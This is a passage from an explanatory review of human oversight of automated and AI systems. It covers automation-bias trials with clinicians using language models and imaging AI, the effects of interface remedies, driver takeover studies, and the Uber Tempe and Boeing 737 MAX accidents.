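An obvious response to these results is to train people better. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

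The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored it for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence and its proposed next steps.

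The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Use of the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. If the rest were unaffected, the loss in those cases was about 40 points among participants who consulted the model. If both assumptions hold, the average understates the effect of a wrong answer on someone who reads it.

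The trial showed that physicians were still open to the model's errors after 20 hours of training, which included practice in criticising its answers. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not measure whether the training helped, or by how much. No group worked without the model, so part of the difference may again be the benefit of good advice.

### Pathologists who split the difference

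*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested more experienced people, using errors that the AI model made itself. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with a working AI model that was accurate on about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

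The estimate matters because a laboratory uses it to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. The study set the threshold at 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the participant had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper reports those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as automation bias.

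The AI made participants' estimates more accurate on average, although the switches across the threshold did slightly more harm than good. The average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.55 points to 11.74 without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it.

Both can happen because the participants tended to compromise. A statistical model of their answers gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. Suppose a pathologist correctly judges a sample to be 20% tumour, and the AI puts it at 40%. A compromise of about 30% is above the threshold, so the laboratory runs the test on a sample with too little tumour. The test may then miss a mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment. Averaging two opinions is usually a good way to estimate a quantity, but here the laboratory uses the estimate to decide whether to run the test.

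There were 19 of these overturned judgments with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown made them worse, raising the average error from 19 points to about 28. It also increased the weight of the AI's estimate to 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less. Rosbach and colleagues note that a ten-second timer is a poor imitation of the real pressure on a pathologist, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

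As in the eye-tracking experiment, nobody judged the images twice without AI. People often change their estimates of tumour percentage from one look to the next, so some of the 38 reversals may have happened anyway.

### Why the rates differ so much

People seem to be misled 7% of the time in some experiments and 80% in others, but much of the difference comes from the researchers using different denominators. The 7% in the pathology experiment is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, for example, there were 140 chances to be misled, and 38 reversals would be 27% of them.

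*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides the clearest example, because one experiment yields several rates. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened and displayed possible diagnoses in 140 of them, and ran in the background without showing the doctor anything in the other 120.

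The displayed AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them. These 29 were 57% of the consultations with wrong advice and 21% of all consultations in which the AI was displayed. But doctors also made the same mistake as the hidden AI in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where it was wrong, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and software. After adjustment, the rate of matching errors was 17 percentage points higher when the wrong diagnosis was displayed, with a confidence interval (−3 to +37 points) that includes no effect.

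The same AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without it had no reference materials, so the comparison favors the AI, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes it. Even so, an experiment that counted only the 29 matching errors would have badly misrepresented this product.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Result | Counted over |
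|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | 19.8% to 45.5% rated correctly | Images with a wrong suggestion |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 cases | 39% of cancers found, 71% unaided | Cancers the AI missed |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of the estimates | Early residents 45.3% correct, 77.3% with right estimates | Cases with a wrong estimate |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | 58.33% correct | All sounds in the last block |
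| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Score of 73.3%, 84.9% with sound advice | All six cases |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Model's own errors | 7% correct at first, then overturned | All assisted estimates |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations | 57% matched the wrong diagnosis | Consultations with a wrong diagnosis |

The difficulty of checking also varies. An advanced resident can compare a risk estimate with a written description in seconds, but a radiologist looking for a faint tumour that the AI has not marked has no mark to check. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check because it points to a place, while checking a diagnosis from a language model takes much the same reasoning as making one. No experiment has tested this directly, but it is consistent with the finding that people did better with false marks than with missing ones.

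These experiments could overstate or understate how well people catch errors in practice. Participants who see a wrong answer every few minutes may grow suspicious and catch more than they would in a clinic, where errors are rarer and, by Bainbridge's argument about monitoring, more likely to be missed. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care. Nobody can correct the published figures for both effects, so a hospital should not use them as its own error rate.

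A hospital can still use these experiments to decide what to measure. In the hypothetical breast clinic, the AI misses 10 tumours in 100. If the clinic's radiologists behaved like the NHS readers, they would find about seven of those 10 unaided but only four with the AI, so the clinic would miss about three more tumours in every 100. To make up for this, the AI's marks on the other 90 tumours would have to help the radiologists find at least three or four that they would otherwise have overlooked. Whether the marks do so depends on how radiologists perform on ordinary cases, and these experiments deliberately included few of them.

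### Drivers asked to take back control

Experiments on drivers measure time as well as accuracy, because a correct response that comes too late does not prevent a crash. In a typical study, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a driving simulator while the automation drives. An alarm then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to make the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals.

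Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of take-over time in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take control. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 75 metres in that time. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A driver who has used a traffic jam feature for months without an alarm has not had that practice.

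The average takeover time also hides how slow some drivers are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no danger and they could choose their moment. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 700 metres in 26 seconds. Some of the delay was surely caution, since nothing forced the drivers to hurry, but a designer who allows only the average time gives many drivers too little.

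Gold and colleagues compared takeover warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013). Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner, but their responses were generally worse. Reaction time alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a driver has regained situation awareness.

All of these drivers had an alarm. A person supervising a Level 2 system may get none, because the system may not detect the hazard. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested this situation with real cars on a test track. The 76 participants supervised highly reliable automation for about half an hour, and then the automation failed to respond to a stationary car or a bag in their path. The researchers had explained the system's limits to the drivers, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even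 so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

This experiment directly tested a common safeguard. Many cars check that the driver is watching the road or holding the wheel, and the 21 drivers who crashed could have passed such a check until impact. They had seen the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. As with the heart sounds, the researchers arranged the failure, so the 28% crash rate can't be applied to real roads.

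## Experiments on interface remedies and on removing the person

Reminders to watch the road did not prevent the crashes on the test track. Designers of medical AI have tried other remedies, changing what appears beside a recommendation, when it appears, and what users learn beforehand. Each remedy aims at calibrated reliance, so a trial has to measure both how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. If it measured only the rejection of wrong advice, a warning that made people distrust all advice would look like a success.

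### Explanations

An explanation should help people catch errors by showing what an answer is based on. If a screen showed that a model had called a mole malignant because of the ruler beside it, a dermatologist would know to ignore the result.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low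 bone density.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The fault was visible in the heatmaps, but most clinicians evidently did not recognise it. A doctor cannot tell from a bright patch over the ribs whether the model relied on the bone or on the lung behind it. Another explanation method might also have highlighted a different area, as the test on images of moles showed.

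Language models can explain their answers in words, which are easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's advice as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

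This is the best result for explanations so far, but it does not show that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. However, this restriction removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

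The list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to accept errors. Those who saw it followed a wrong leading diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses before settling on one, so a list may look as though someone has already considered the alternatives.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations can help people use a good model, but there is little evidence that they help people recognize a bad one. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looking for lung lesions reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons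 whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, but only to 88.5% when an explanation was added. The review rated just eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. For rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that adding reasoning did not undo the harm from biased answers.

### Confidence displays and withheld answers

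A confidence score is meant to direct a person's effort to doubtful cases. This works only if the score is lower when the AI is wrong and the person can do better than the AI on those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that its confidence was low did not improve their decisions. It also cites a finding that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate.

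In a more promising trial, the score came from other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT-5.1's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

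The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Inserted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes itself, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. If all three raters shared the error, the light would be green. A green light on an error could do harm, because people also respond to unwarranted confidence from an AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that tested displays of certainty, and in one, clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

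A system can also withhold its doubtful answers. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that a person who receives no answer will decide as if the AI did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again with patients in respiratory failure. Instead of a harmful prediction, some clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them. The clinicians had already confirmed they understood that this message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

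| Where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The screen still showed predictions for the other possible diseases, which may have drawn clinicians' attention away from the disease whose prediction was withheld. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among the rest, though the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

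### Cited sources

Citations let users check a model's answer against an outside source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for the most relevant passages. CORA gives these to a language model, which answers the question and cites the passages it used.

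The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

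| Starting point | What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Considering the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating them found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it discusses the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified. They suggest testing interfaces that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject.

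The difference between 8 in 23 and 23 in 25 is large, but it does not prove that citations caused physicians to give way, because the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing ones. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already wavering may have been more inclined to see support for it. The groups are also small, and the confidence interval for 8 in 23 (34.8%) runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

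The overall gain is uncertain too, because the study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without CORA or with only a textbook. Some answers probably changed because the physicians thought again. Physicians abandoned 23 right answers. They did so in 17 of the 48 decisions where wrong advice contradicted a right answer, but wrong advice does not explain the other six. The questions also came only from the 45.5% for which the system's own check found enough relevant text.

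CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers. With the same search system, GPT-5 answered 93.0% of benchmark questions correctly. A newer model would therefore give physicians fewer wrong answers, but those might come with equally convincing citations.

### Order of presentation and training

Cognitive forcing did not help the physicians in Schlicker's experiment, where the AI was failing. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used a model that worked well to test whether the AI or the clinician should answer first. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its conclusions with the clinician's, and comment on the differences. The 70 clinicians scored 85% on written cases when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. Clinicians scored 75% with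 only conventional resources such as reference websites.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. When the AI went second, their scores on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

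Answering second also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Clinicians had pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to ignore them. A clinician may then mistake an AI repeating their opinion for independent confirmation. Designers can prevent this by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded one, but the trial did not do this in either order.

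Training requires no change to the screen. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The scoping review on AI-assisted decisions likewise found that knowing more about AI had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse. A specific warning may help more than general knowledge. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), students who learned how often an AI erred picked up less of its bias. But they were 175 undergraduates classifying patches of coloured cells for an imaginary disease, so the result is weak evidence about experienced doctors.

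### Correct advice that cardiologists rejected

Most of these remedies try to make people more careful about accepting advice, but people also reject correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) with and without an AI. Half of the patients had severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and many people with this condition die if they are not treated.

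The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4% of them alone and 83.8% with the AI, an increase that was not statistically significant. They still missed about 16 in every 100 severe cases after the AI had flagged them. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease in which the valve is narrow but the pressure difference across it is modest. In those cases, the share they found rose only from 66.4% alone to 71.7% with the AI.

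This is under-reliance, or disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's terms. It was partly justified, because the cardiologists could not know that the AI would catch every severe case. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients an expert panel had classed as moderate, so about 15% of its flags were false alarms by the panel's standard. No cardiologist consistently accepted the AI's advice, but all of them read faster with it, by 24% on average.

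The researchers had developed the AI, and some of them work for the company behind it. When they left out one cardiologist whose accuracy had worsened, the improvement in the other four became significant. That is weak evidence, since dropping the participant whose results most contradict a hypothesis usually makes the result look better. With only five readers, one person's habits also have a large effect on the average.

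A warning about automation bias would probably have made these cardiologists perform worse. A hospital has to find out which mistake its staff make with its AI before it chooses a remedy.

### The case for removing the person

If people make a good AI's answers less accurate, a hospital could improve accuracy by leaving people out of the decision. The CORA experiment supports this. By Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was right in 473 of the 521 decisions where the physician began with the right answer, and in 171 of the 215 where the physician began with a wrong one. Copying CORA every time would therefore have been right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used their judgment.

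The pattern extends well beyond medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person to a more accurate AI lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

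In one of these experiments, people classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The update does not support the conclusion that newer systems had solved the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on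 only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small.

Results vary more in medical trials of language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. That trial prompted one by Everett and colleagues, who narrowed the gap by redesigning the exchange between clinicians and the AI. Their AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the 85% and 82% that clinicians scored with it. Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so the argument for removing the person has probably become stronger.

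Defenders of human involvement reply that the test cases had already been prepared for the AI. Someone had questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and written up the relevant findings. Everett and colleagues add that language models learn from many texts in this format, so they may do better on written cases than with real patients. This is a good reason to doubt that 87% would carry over to a ward. It shows that someone must gather the information, but it doesn't show that a doctor should be able to overrule the AI's conclusion.

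Experiments also include too few rare failures. Everett's figure for the AI alone comes from 30 answers to six cases. The heart AI caught all 100 severe cases, but an AI that misses 3% of such cases would still do that about one time in 20. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, calculate that a hospital would need about 1,000 cases with confirmed diagnoses to expect ten examples of a serious harm that occurs in 1% of them. A test on today's patients also does not show how the AI will perform after the scanner or software changes.

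This reply assumes that a person would catch what the tests missed, but experiments do not support that assumption well. *Confirmation bias* cites a study in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone, even on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Most of the physicians in Schlicker's study did not report that their AI was failing.

People might do better if they judged cases independently. In an example by Amoei and colleagues, a hospital compares an AI with unaided clinicians on 1,000 cases. Both are wrong in 15 cases, only the clinicians are wrong in 80, and only the AI in 60, so the AI makes 75 errors and the clinicians 95. The 15 shared errors are about twice as many as chance would produce, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. But the clinicians are right in 60 of the 75 cases the AI gets wrong, and removing them loses all of those corrections.

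To benefit from them, the hospital must decide which is right in the 140 cases where exactly one of the two is wrong. Always siding with the clinician would leave 95 errors, more than the AI makes alone. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently. That clinician would have to settle more than 57% of the 140 correctly for the arrangement to produce fewer errors than the AI alone. It would require an unaided reading of every case and a second reading of about one in seven.

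People also remain responsible for an AI that decides alone. Someone has to install it, decide which patients it may assess, check it after updates and answer for its mistakes. Amoei and colleagues want named people to have the power to pause it. Removing a person from each decision moves human work elsewhere, as it does in driverless cars with remote helpers. This is a good reason to keep people responsible for the system, but a poor reason to have someone check every answer. A clinician who is there mainly to take responsibility, and has no realistic chance of catching errors, is a moral crumple zone.

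A hospital could instead divide the work and give the AI the parts it does best. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain the association.

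### Two standards for oversight

An arrangement can meet one of Schlicker's two standards for oversight and fail the other. The result depends on whether a hospital compares the person and the AI together with the AI alone (the *AI-alone standard*) or with the person alone (the *person-alone standard*):

| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
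|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | No | Yes |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | No | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues (2025), harmful predictions shown | 62% | About 11% | 50% | Yes | No |

The last row covers only predictions that the researchers selected because nearly all were wrong. Clinicians rejected many of them and so did far better than the AI, but they would have done even better without seeing the predictions.

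The AI-alone standard makes sense where a hospital could let the AI decide by itself, because a person who does not improve on the AI adds cost and may add errors. Where the law or the hospital requires a clinician to decide, the person-alone standard applies. If the person is there in case the AI breaks down, the hospital has to test them with an AI that is breaking down, since good results in normal operation do not show how they would respond to a breakdown.

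No arrangement can meet the person-alone standard in every decision, because anyone who takes advice will sometimes take bad advice. A hospital therefore has to apply the standard to groups of cases, and the result can depend on how it groups them. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, predictions from the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Clinicians' average accuracy would therefore rise as long as fewer than about one in five predictions were biased. But if the biased predictions all concerned patients aged 80 or over, the AI could meet the standard for the hospital as a whole while making diagnosis worse for those patients.

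## Accident investigations in transport

Accident investigators start from a real crash and work backwards through recordings, design documents and interviews, so they can trace a death to a rule in the software or a decision about staffing. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers choose when the automation will fail.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system and was testing it on public roads, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator:

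| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
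| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
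| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected the woman early but took another 4.4 seconds to predict that she would be fully in the car's path. It predicted an object's movement from its class and its previous positions. For example, it treated an unknown object as stationary, and normally predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions, so it never had a long enough record to show that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

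The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, the goals it could assign did not include crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because its training course prepared operators for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. They expected the operator to act during that second, but the system did not signal that the delay had started. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

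A rough calculation suggests that the late prediction mattered more than the delay. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 27 metres to stop. Immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

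The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The factory braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a British research organisation repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

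The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, and this change allowed it to run more cars. Managers could check on operators through the inward-facing camera, but they rarely did unless someone reported a violation. The few checks they made caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. The test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety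 manager despite having no experience in safety management.

### The control loop around the test car

A control structure for the test car has the state of Arizona at the top, then Uber's managers, the operator, the driving system and the car on the road. The operator and the driving system could both steer and brake. Each row below is one link in that structure:

| Link | What happened in Tempe | Would software testing cover it? |
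|---|---|---|
| Road to driving system (sensor data) | The system detected the woman but kept reclassifying her | Yes, if the testers include someone crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Driving system to brakes (commands) | One-second delay, then a gradual slowdown | Yes, but the system would pass because it followed its design |
| Driving system to operator (alerts) | The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact | Partly: a test shows that the alert sounds, but not that anyone can respond in time |
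| Road to operator (direct view) | The operator was looking down | No |
| Operator to car (steering and braking) | Steering began 0.02 seconds before impact | Partly: a test shows that the controls work, but not that a person will use them |
| Managers to operator (rules, training, staffing) | One person did the work of two | No |
| Operator to managers (video) | Nobody appears to have watched it | No |
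| State to company (approval and oversight) | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process | No |

Better software would have prevented the death in the Tempe crash. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, the system classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A component test with a jaywalker could have exposed the problem beforehand, so the crash is weaker evidence against software testing than it first appears.

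Uber was running a prototype that it expected to make mistakes. Its argument for running it on public roads depended on the operator catching those mistakes, and testing the software could not show that she would. The NTSB similarly says that the risk from a developmental system's limits depends on the other protections around it. Uber had weakened several of those protections, each for a reason that made sense on its own. It disabled the factory braking to avoid radar interference, delayed its own braking to avoid false alarms, and removed the second employee to run more cars.

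### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and their pilots lost control even though they were watching their instruments. The automation involved was conventional software that followed rules engineers had written, so the case is evidence about interfaces but not about AI.

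The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In both crashes, that sensor gave a false high reading. When the pilots raised the nose with switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times.

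Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It judged the risk tolerable because it expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already trained for, and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

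In a 2019 review, the NTSB found a further problem with the assumption. In its simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabiliser but had not reproduced the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall while the cockpit showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crews had to find the cause among several alarms, some of which pointed to a different emergency.

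Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew could not have had an accurate process model of the aircraft, however well they had studied. A message that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the airlines until after the first crash.

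Information alone was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew either. Boeing had already issued instructions for dealing with a false MCAS activation. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

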